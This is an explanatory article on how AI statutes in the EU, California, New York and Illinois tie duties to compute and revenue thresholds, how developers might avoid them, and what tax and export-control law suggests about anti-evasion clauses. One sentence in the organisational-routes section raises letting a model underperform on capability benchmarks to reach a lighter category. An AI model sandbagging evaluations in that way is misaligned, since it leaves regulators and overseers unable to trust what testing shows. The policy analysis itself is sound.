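# Anti-evasion clauses and substance-over-form tests for AI regulation

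## Thresholds in AI law and the rules that protect thresholds elsewhere

An anti-evasion clause applies a law to conduct arranged to escape it, even if the conduct fits the letter of an exclusion or stays below a threshold. Such clauses usually rely on a substance-over-form test, under which a court or agency classifies an arrangement by what it does, regardless of how it is labeled or documented. Tax and financial law have used both for decades. They are now relevant to AI law because the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all attach duties to AI models above a numerical threshold, and a developer can often structure its models or companies to stay below one.

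### What a compute threshold measures

The main number is training compute, the count of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares a chip's speed to the speed of a car, and training compute to the distance the car has travelled. Most of the operations go into pre-training, the first long run in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples and takes far less compute. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Inference means running a finished model to answer a user. One answer takes little compute, but a popular service can in time use far more compute on answers than it used on training.

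Legislators care about what a model can do, but capability is hard to write into a statute, so they use compute as a stand-in. The link between the two comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships showing that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Ability at practical tasks also rises, but less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the skill appeared fairly suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for preferring compute to other measures: it tracks capability; a developer can estimate it before training starts; outsiders can check it; and it tracks cost, so the duties fall on the companies with the most money.

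Writers in this literature agree that training compute is an inexact proxy for capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about thirty months, so a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models even if no developer tried to evade it. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, as developers get more of their gains from synthetic data and from letting models reason longer at inference. They would use a threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models at a given time, rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

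### Where the lines stand

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets out when a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is classed as a model "with systemic risk". The European Commission (2025) describes this risk in its guidelines as specific to the most advanced models and capable of a significant impact on the Union market. A model falls in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. A model below the threshold can still fall in the class because of its capabilities or because the Commission designates it.

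The EU threshold did not change in 2026, although the Commission can change it by delegated act, without new legislation. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, left 10^25 in Article 51, as the marked-up text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne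 Clarke, 2026) shows, and that remains the law as of early December.

California, New York and Illinois share one set of definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (broad training data, general output, many possible tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a person who trains, or starts to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws have the same scope, except that New York requires some connection with the state and exempts academic research at accredited universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends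 the RAISE Act* explains that New York's 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with the revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies both the compute and revenue thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
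|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Compute line | Above 10^25 (presumption) | Above 10^26 (definition) | Above 10^26 (definition) | Above 10^26 (definition) |
| Duties above it | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including adversarial tests; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Transparency report at release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Transparency report at release; report incidents within 72 hours | Transparency report at release; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers |
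| Further duties above $500 million in revenue | No revenue line | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; file a statement of ownership; pay a share of the regulator's costs | Publish and follow a safety framework; file an annual disclosure statement; hire an independent auditor every year |

The benefit of staying below a threshold depends on the threshold. In the EU, a provider under the 10^25 threshold avoids the evaluations and risk mitigation, but it must still meet the ordinary duties of Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model openly gains more, because the Act also exempts it from most of the documentation unless the model presents systemic risk. Andrš (2026)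 warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models that a company keeps in-house and never releases.

Under the state laws, a model below 10^26 operations brings no duties, but duties increase more at the revenue threshold. A frontier developer with $450 million in revenue publishes a fairly short report with each release and reports incidents. At $510 million, it must also write and comply with a framework covering risk thresholds, mitigations, security of the model's weights and internal use. In Illinois, it must also give an outside auditor the unredacted documents. In California, according to Gluck's summary, the attorney general can bring a civil action only against large frontier developers, so the revenue threshold also determines who can face a penalty.

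The penalties are modest for companies of this size in California, at up to $1 million per violation, and in New York, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's penalties are more severe. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover and an order to withdraw the model from the market. Published estimates put the cost of bringing some AI systems and models into line with the EU Act at up to €400,000, which is far less than the cost of a frontier training run. If developers do arrange their work around these thresholds, they are more likely to be avoiding delay, disclosure and the risk of breaching a framework they wrote themselves than saving on compliance costs.

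### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Lawyers separate avoidance, which arranges affairs within the letter of a law, from evasion, which breaks it. A developer whose training run took 1.3 × 10^26 operations and who reports 0.9 × 10^26 is evading. A statute needs no special clause to forbid this, but regulators need a way to detect it, which is hard. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asks for the capacity to verify claims about compute. At the other extreme, a developer that trains a small model because its customers want a cheap one also avoids the duties, but no legislator would object.

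*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and is economically rational, in that it brings some tangible benefit compared with compliance. In one of its examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified.

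Yew and colleagues sort such moves by whether they target a law's scope, its exemptions, or the categories that decide how heavy the burden is. How staying under a compute threshold is classified depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU it moves a firm between categories, since the lighter duties still apply, while in the American states it takes the firm outside the law's scope. Their catalogue is mostly hypotheses supported by older cases from other fields. They say that few examples have been documented so far of firms making such moves in response to the AI Act, so a drafter is working more from incentives and analogy than from a record of abuse.

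Their second condition matters most, and it is hard to apply to thresholds. Suppose a developer builds a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that performs as well as models above 10^26. If the legislature meant to regulate very large training runs, the model is outside the law and the developer has done nothing objectionable. If the legislature meant to regulate dangerous capability and chose compute because it was easy to count, the model defeats the law's purpose. The purpose is clear in the EU text, where the number is only evidence of capability. It is less clear in the state texts, where the number is the definition itself. Yet the legislative findings in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refer to care proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks, which suggests that capability is the concern. Anyone adding an anti-evasion clause to a law of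 this type would do well to state the threshold's purpose in the same law, because otherwise the first case will be an argument about legislative intent.

### Rules, standards and the case for having both

A rule settles what the law requires before anyone acts, while a standard leaves part of that for a judge or an official to decide afterwards. "No faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. A compute threshold is close to a pure rule. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the usual starting point in the economics of the subject, argues that the choice depends largely on how often the law will be applied. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that recur often, while standards suit cases that are few and varied.

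The provisions that protect a threshold differ in breadth too. A specific anti-avoidance rule blocks one particular kind of manoeuvre. The American wash-sale rule, for example, disallows a tax loss on a share if the seller buys the same share within thirty days before or after the sale. A general anti-abuse rule covers a whole statute or tax code and cancels the benefit of abusive arrangements whether or not anyone foresaw them, so it has to be a standard. The AI statutes already contain specific protections. Counting later fine-tuning towards 10^26 stops a developer from training in stages and reporting only the first, and including affiliates' revenue blocks the simplest corporate split. Illinois also defines "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. None of the threshold definitions in the four laws depends on why a developer ended up below the threshold.

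David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, made the economic case for adding a standard, chiefly in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Any rule simple enough to use gets some unusual cases wrong. In most fields these cases are too rare to matter much, but taxpayers choose their transactions with the rules in mind. Once advisers find a transaction that a rule taxes too lightly, people who would never have thought of it start doing it, and the rare case becomes common. A legislature that has only rules must respond with a patch, which gets other unusual cases wrong. Over time the code grows long and intricate, mostly to deal with transactions that exist because of the code. A background standard that overrides the rules in abusive cases breaks this cycle. Drafters can leave a rule short and slightly wrong because nobody can profit much from the errors, and the great majority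 of taxpayers never come near the standard.

Applied to AI, the argument favours keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a clause for arrangements that abuse it, instead of lengthening the definition each time someone finds a new way to train. It is less certain how well the argument applies. Weisbach's *Ten Truths about Tax Shelters* (2002) treats tax planning as effort that produces nothing of value, so society loses nothing by deterring it. A developer that gets the same performance from half the compute has produced something valuable, even if it did so partly to stay under a threshold. A clause that punished this would discourage useful research, but one that only applied the safety duties to the resulting model would do much less damage.

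An anti-evasion clause does not automatically deter evasion. Suppose the duties cost a developer *C*, rearranging to escape them costs *R*, the chance that a regulator applies the clause is *p*, and the penalty if it does is *F*. With a threshold and no clause, rearranging pays whenever *C* is greater than *R*. With the clause, a developer that loses must bear the duties and pay the penalty as well, so rearranging pays only if (1 − *p*)*C* − *pF* is greater than *R*. If, to use invented figures, the duties cost $10 million, the rearrangement costs $2 million and there is a single penalty of $1 million, the developer is deterred only if it puts *p* above roughly 73 percent. A vague clause that a regulator seldom uses would leave most of the incentive to rearrange in place.

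The main objection to this approach is that it removes the certainty the threshold was chosen to provide. A developer can work out before training whether a planned run will pass 10^26, but not whether an official will later call its plan abusive. A cautious company at 7 × 10^25 may take on the full set of duties, or drop the project, to be safe. Weisbach's answer is that the uncertainty falls mainly on those who plan around the line, as it should. That seems right as long as few developers are near the line for ordinary reasons, but it will become less true. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports only a handful of models above 10^26 now and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many others will presumably fall just below the line without trying to avoid the rules. Tax advisers can also use decades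 of decided cases to judge roughly which plans are risky. An AI clause would have no such cases, so its text would have to provide more of the guidance, beginning with a description of the conduct it is meant to catch.

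## Listing the conduct a clause must catch

A developer can stay below a threshold by getting performance from sources other than the compute the law counts, as with distillation. It can also leave the model as it is and move the training, the revenue or the legal role to another party. A drafter needs a list of both kinds of conduct before choosing a test, because a clause written only to catch distillation would miss the use of a shell company.

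### Technical routes

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) give the fullest list of technical routes around compute thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, which covers the EU Act and Executive Order 14110. That American order, which President Trump later revoked, used the same 10^26 figure as today's state laws. They examine four techniques. For fine-tuning, they estimate how much extra training makes a detectable difference to a model. For the other three, they estimate how much training compute a developer could save without losing capability.

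The simplest way to evade a compute threshold is to train a model below it, then continue training on general data and call the extra work fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, so Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a limit that would cover disguised retraining but not ordinary fine-tuning. They based it on the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result in which a model's prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. Error in those experiments varies by about 1 percent, so a 2 percent fall is the smallest that one can confidently attribute to extra training. To produce that fall, compute must grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144. They round the 14.4 percent increase up to 15 and would count fine-tuning towards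 the threshold once it exceeds that share of the original compute, whether in one run or over several.

The 15 percent figure marks the point where an improvement becomes detectable, which is quite different from the point where it becomes dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a training method that sharply improved results on some tasks with between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original compute. The state laws avoid the question by counting all fine-tuning, but the figure is still useful to a legislature that wants to exempt people who make small changes to a large model.

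Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. Besides distillation, reuse includes kickstarting, in which a trained system is used to train a new one that may surpass it, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier systems to speed up reinforcement learning (training by reward). Their evidence for distillation includes Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. In other experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary models of equal performance. A kickstarted system matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors, but only 2 to 5 times less to beat them.

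Model expansion enlarges a trained model by adding untrained parts, then trains the result. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Published experiments report savings in training compute of roughly 20 to 76 percent. One method saved 44.7 percent on the language model BERT-Base and 22.5 percent on GPT2-Medium. The method that saved 76 percent on an image model saved only 39 percent on BERT-Base.

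Extra inference shifts computation from training to use. A model trained in the usual proportions with 10^24 operations needs about 10^11 operations at inference, but it can use more by, for example, producing many answers and keeping the best. Drawing on an earlier analysis by Villalobos, the paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at inference can make up for about 100 times less in training. On that estimate, a 10^24 model that uses 10^14 operations on a request performs about as well as a 10^26 model used normally. In mathematics and coding the trade-off extends further, with five or six orders of magnitude more inference making up for three or four orders of magnitude less training.

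That much inference is expensive, and Pistillo and Villalobos suspect that the cost of every answer will deter most developers. Cost is a weaker deterrent where a few good answers are enough to cause harm, such as when someone wants to find a single software vulnerability. If the customer decides how long a model works on a problem, the developer also cannot know at release how much inference the model will use.

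| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | What Pistillo and Villalobos would do to a 10^26 threshold | Position under the state definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None; it adds capability after the first run | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | Counted in full |
| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold to 10^25 | No mention of the teacher's training |
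| Model expansion | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 for caution | Probably counted as a material modification, but the threshold stays the same |
| Extra inference | About 100 times; 1,000 to 10,000 times in mathematics and coding | Add the training compute that the extra inference replaces | Not counted |

These numbers are too rough to copy into a statute. Pistillo and Villalobos say that they come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings, and many of the models were tiny by current standards. The tenfold figure for reuse also mixes model size with training compute. Some of the examples, such as TinyBERT, are 7.5 times smaller than their teachers, so they take less compute to run, but that does not show how much compute their training took. In every case, the teacher already existed. A developer that has to train its own teacher first uses more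 compute in total, so distillation gets it under a threshold only if the law counts each model separately. The EU Act partly combines the counts, since one of its recitals includes compute used to generate synthetic data. That appears to cover generating examples for a student but not training the teacher that produced them.

Newer work has made two of the routes, synthetic data and heavier use of inference, more important, though it has not settled how large they are. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, OpenAI's o1 was a recent example of a model built to use more inference, and they thought the technique might matter more in future. Erben and colleagues already treat synthetic data and longer reasoning as major sources of progress. Both improve a model outside the main training run, so ordinary practice will probably resemble these two loopholes more and more.

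Developers can also combine models. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a "mixture of agents" in which researchers passed answers among six openly available models. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well a model follows instructions, although each of the six had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. The result shows that a product can be more capable than the training compute of its largest component suggests, though one such test does not prove that the combination equals GPT-4o across the board. Harned also mentions model merging, which joins parts of several models into one, with no obvious way to count the compute that went into the result.

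### Organisational routes

For organisational conduct, a drafter can use Yew and colleagues' three tiers (scope, exemptions and categories) as a checklist of boundaries that a company might move across.

Attempts to escape a law's scope usually involve geography. A provider can run its models outside the EU, hand their outputs to a person or a conventional program there, and send only the resulting decision into the EU. It can then argue that nobody in the EU used an AI system's output. Google made a similar argument in a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, saying that its processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case and looked instead at where users had taken and uploaded the photographs.

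Firms may relabel their work to fit an exemption. The EU Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues expect some firms to classify commercial work as research until the product is nearly ready. They compare this with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities, so a drafter there would want to know whether the exemption still applies when a company pays a university to train a model and then licenses it.

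At the tier of categories, a company accepts that the law applies but aims for a lighter class. Chrysler designed one of its 2001 models to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. To avoid a tax on imported trucks, it brought the vehicles in as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. An AI developer could spread training over many devices and claim it cannot tell how much compute the run took. It could also pass the provider's duties to a customer by describing its system's intended uses very narrowly. Where a category depends on measured capability, a developer might choose favourable benchmarks or let a model underperform on them.

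The hidden teacher combines technical and organisational methods. In Harned's version, a company trains a teacher model above the EU threshold, keeps it off the EU market, and sells only a smaller student model there. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher "incognito" and think the plan's success depends on whether regulators check for models that a company never releases. Harned doubts that it would work in the EU, because the Act also allows models to be classified by benchmarks and other indicators.

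Most of this is prediction, since Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU Act. US chip export controls provide better evidence of how companies respond to numerical thresholds written for AI.

### Chips designed to an export limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and, as eeNews Europe reported, perform 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

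Within weeks Chinese sellers were advertising a substitute, the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that a distributor's specifications listed a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Lee that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. An analyst at CCS Insight described it as a repackaged A100 designed to avoid the restrictions, but he thought the slower connection was a real drawback in data centres that use thousands of chips together. Nvidia had estimated that about $400 million of sales in a single quarter were at risk. Fortune (2023) reported that the company modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way and renamed it for the Chinese market.

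All of this was lawful and fairly open. The agency's test had set two limits, and Nvidia lowered its chips' transfer rate to fall below one of them. A year later the agency concluded that chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as those it controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the test, and, as National Law Review explains, the new version dropped the transfer rate. The performance limit stayed the same but was expressed in a new unit, "total processing performance", which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so 600 at 8 bits becomes 4,800. A chip at or above 4,800 now needed a licence regardless of its transfer rate.

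Buyers might get round a limit on each chip by purchasing more, smaller chips, so the agency also added a measure of performance density, which relates processing performance to chip area. A chip with a performance of only 1,600 came under the strictest control if its density was 5.92 or more. For chips in a middle band below that, exporters could notify the agency and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. An AI statute could similarly require a short notice for models somewhat below 10^26 and impose full duties above it.

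The 2023 rule also cites reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It therefore extended the licence requirement to buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce a later rule on worldwide chip exports, and some companies apparently assumed that the requirement for subsidiaries had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) describes how this raised the question of whether Chinese AI firms had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance confirming that the requirement still depended on where the buyer's parent has its headquarters.

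Renting was harder to control, because a Chinese company that rents computing power in a third country never imports a chip. A commenter raised this in response to the 2022 rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. Its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. That equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's computing among linked buildings. The control also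 covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the purpose as preventing circumvention through remote computing in third countries.

The controls have also been loosened in some respects. Baker McKenzie reports that since January 2026 the agency has considered applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under conditions that include outside testing. Previously, it presumed that such applications would be refused.

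The episode closely follows the cycle Weisbach described in tax, where companies plan around a rule and the legislator answers with a longer one. Nvidia redesigned the chip in a few weeks, while the agency took about a year to respond and four years to cover rented computing. The pressure to plan around the 10^26 threshold in AI law is probably weaker, because hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter depended on the chip limit, far more than any published estimate of the cost of complying with an AI statute. But a chip has a public specification, and a reporter could identify the A800's purpose from a distributor's website, whereas nobody outside a company can look up the size of a training run. The shortage of documented cases under the AI laws is therefore weak evidence that developers are not planning around them.

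### Avoidance, saving and progress

A developer may have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations because it wanted to escape the law, because a larger run cost too much, or because better methods made a larger run unnecessary. The number of operations is the same in all three cases, and the technique is often the same too.

Developers will usually have genuine commercial reasons for such conduct, and these will often be stronger than the wish to avoid regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $100 million. If model expansion saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute, it saves roughly $20 million to $76 million, far more than it costs to write a transparency report. Distillation also saves money, because a small model costs less to run for millions of users. A developer may distil to cut costs and also welcome the legal effect. Any test based on the developer's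 purpose has to deal with such mixed motives.

If technical progress lets the whole industry get the same performance from half the compute, the threshold is out of date and the legislature should change it. An anti-evasion clause is a poor substitute because it would classify keeping up with the field as abuse. Yew and colleagues, who study loopholes, accept that exploiting one can produce innovation that benefits society. Even so, a model that falls below the threshold through technical progress may be as dangerous as one deliberately kept below it. To cover both, a legislature would need a clause that depends on the model's capability.

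### Six invented cases

The following hypothetical cases are for trying out the tests in later sections. They all use the state thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

1. A developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its lawyers point out the threshold, and because of the law it stops the run at 9.5 × 10^25. The motive could hardly be clearer, yet the developer really has built a smaller model. By the scaling law behind the 15 percent figure, the model's prediction error is about 3.6 percent higher than the full run would have given, a detectable loss but a small one.

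2. A developer with the same budget of 1.2 × 10^26 operations trains two models of 6 × 10^25 each and sells them as one product. Neither model reaches the threshold, while the two together exceed it by a fifth. The case matters because the statutes count compute by model and customers buy a product. Two half-sized models are not automatically as capable as one large one, although the mixture-of-agents result suggests that a good combination can come close.

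3. A foreign company, created for the purpose, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and licenses it back to the American developer behind the plan. The model is three times over the threshold, and nobody has trimmed or divided anything. What has changed is the identity and location of the trainer. The state definitions attach to the person who trains a frontier model, and here the company that uses it did not.

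4. A company with $10 million in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A firm with $2 billion in revenue funds the work and directs it but owns no shares. The small company is a frontier developer in any event, so the dispute concerns only the heavier duties above $500 million, such as the published safety framework. Those duties apply if the law adds the firm's revenue to the company's, and the usual sign of a connection between companies, ownership, is missing.

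5. A developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for internal use. It then distils a student with 4 × 10^25 operations and releases that. The student took 7.5 times less compute than the teacher, which is within the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos consider possible. The teacher is a frontier model even though it stays inside the company. But the transparency report is due when a developer releases a frontier model, and the model that reaches the public falls below the threshold.

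6. A newcomer reaches the same capability as that student with 8 × 10^25 operations, using better methods and no teacher. It has hidden nothing and has no larger model in reserve, and it would have worked in the same way if the law did not exist. Its model presents much the same risk to the public as the distilled one, and it took twice the compute. The case tests whether a clause can reach the distilled student without also treating a more efficient competitor as an evader.

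## Testing purpose and effect: economic substance and general anti-abuse rules in tax

The developer in case 1 follows the letter of the statute, stopping a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations to avoid being covered by it. Tax courts have been deciding for ninety years when this kind of avoidance is allowed. They look at an arrangement's effect, meaning what it changed apart from the tax bill, and its purpose, meaning why the parties entered into it. American law now requires a suspect transaction to pass both tests.

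### From Gregory to the tax code

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. So on 18 September she formed a third company, Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September Averill dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to her, and she sold them at once for $133,333.33.

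The tax statute exempted shares distributed under a "plan of reorganization". It defined a reorganization as a transfer of assets to a company that the transferor or its shareholders then controlled. The transfer to Averill met this definition. Gregory therefore reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88, while the tax authority demanded tax as if United had paid her a dividend.

She lost in the Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice Sutherland accepted that taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax by any means the law permits, and that her motive would not have mattered if a real reorganization had taken place. He asked whether the transaction, apart from the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". Averill had lasted six days and done no business, and he found that the transaction was only a device for transferring shares to her.

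Lawyers can read that opinion narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, Sutherland only interpreted the word "reorganization" to require that a transaction reorganize a business. On the broad reading, courts may disregard any transaction that has no purpose apart from tax, whatever words the statute uses. The court did not need to choose because Gregory lost on either reading, but the judges in *Liberty Global v. United States* split over the difference in 2026.

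The Supreme Court's later cases support both readings. In *Knetsch* (1960) it refused interest deductions on loans that gave the borrower nothing except the deduction. In *Frank Lyon* (1978) it upheld the sale and leaseback of a bank's new building, partly because banking regulation had pushed the parties into that form. In *Cottage Savings* (1991) a savings association exchanged interests in one set of mortgages for interests in a similar set, solely to claim a loss. The court allowed the loss because the mortgages had fallen in value.

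By then the courts of appeals were applying different tests. As Jones (2025), in *Patel v. Commissioner*, recounts for the US Tax Court, some required both a real economic effect and a business purpose, some accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors. Congress settled that question in 2010 with section 7701(o) of the tax code. A transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant" now has economic substance only if it passes two tests, or prongs:

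- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax; and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, apart from federal income tax.

A transaction must pass both prongs. It fails if its only purpose was to save tax, even if it had real consequences, or if it had no real consequences, even if the taxpayer had a sincere business purpose. A taxpayer who relies on expected profit must also show that the profit is substantial compared with the tax saving.

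Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 6662*, a taxpayer who loses a benefit for lack of economic substance owes the tax plus a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment, or 40 percent if the return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Filing an amended return after the tax authority has made contact does not lower the rate. For most tax penalties, a taxpayer can plead reasonable cause, such as good-faith reliance on a competent adviser, but section 6664 removes that defence here. A company can therefore owe the penalty even if it has a careful legal opinion that its plan works.

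### Project Soy

Liberty Global, Inc. is an American telecommunications company with a British parent. In 2018 it held 56.6 percent of Telenet Group Holding, a listed Belgian company, through a British subsidiary. Telenet Group Holding owned the operating business, Telenet Group. The stake had gained $2.4 billion in value, and Liberty Global wanted to move it to the parent without paying American tax on the gain.

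The 2017 tax reform taxed American shareholders every year on most profits of the foreign companies they controlled, and it gave them a deduction for dividends paid out of foreign profits. But the yearly tax fell only on a shareholder who still owned the company on the last day of its tax year. If the shareholder sold before then, that year's profits could escape the yearly tax and still support the deduction. Liberty Global's tax staff called this a "last day of year rule/mismatch" and planned four steps to take advantage of it, under the name Project Soy. The majority opinion in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) describes the plan, and Judge Allison Eid's dissent describes it in more detail.

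1. On 26 December 2018 Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave the holding company a money claim against it. American tax law ignored the claim at this stage, because it treated Telenet Group as a mere division of its owner.

2. The holding company bought a small financing company from Telenet Group for $4. Loans that the financing company had made to Telenet Group now counted as the holding company's own.

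3. Telenet Group replaced some of its common stock with debt and debt-like preferred stock and changed its Belgian corporate form. For American tax purposes it became a separate corporation. Claims that had been invisible while both sides were one taxpayer suddenly existed, and the holding company recorded a gain of $4.6 billion on an exchange with its own subsidiary. By the trial court's count, the first three steps produced $4.8 billion of "earnings and profits", the tax measure of what a company can pay out as dividends.

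4. On 28 December the British subsidiary sold the holding company to Liberty Global's parent for a $3.2 billion note and made the $2.4 billion gain. Gain on selling a controlled foreign company counts as a dividend up to the amount of that company's earnings and profits. With $4.8 billion available, the whole gain became a dividend, and Liberty Global deducted all of it.

In 2019 the Treasury issued a retroactive regulation to close the gap. Liberty Global at first complied and reported almost $2 billion of the new earnings as taxable. Two months later it amended its return, claimed the full $2.4 billion deduction and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court found the regulation invalid because the Treasury had issued it without public notice and comment, but still ruled for the government under the general standard in section 7701(o). The outcome fits Weisbach's argument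 for having both specific rules and a general standard.

Liberty Global had admitted that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose. The appeal therefore depended on whether the economic substance doctrine was "relevant" at all. Liberty Global argued that it was not, because Project Soy complied with every provision it used and the steps were basic business choices, such as how to finance a subsidiary and which corporate form to give it.

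Two of the three judges rejected this in April 2026. In their view, the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend, and Congress had not intended a deduction for profits that escaped the yearly tax. They treated Project Soy as one transaction because its steps took four days and the company admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three without the fourth. They reasoned that if ordinary steps could protect a larger scheme, advisers would put some in every scheme. Congress could still grant a benefit to transactions without economic substance, as it has done for certain export companies. Disregarding the first three steps eliminated the artificial earnings and made the $2.4 billion gain taxable.

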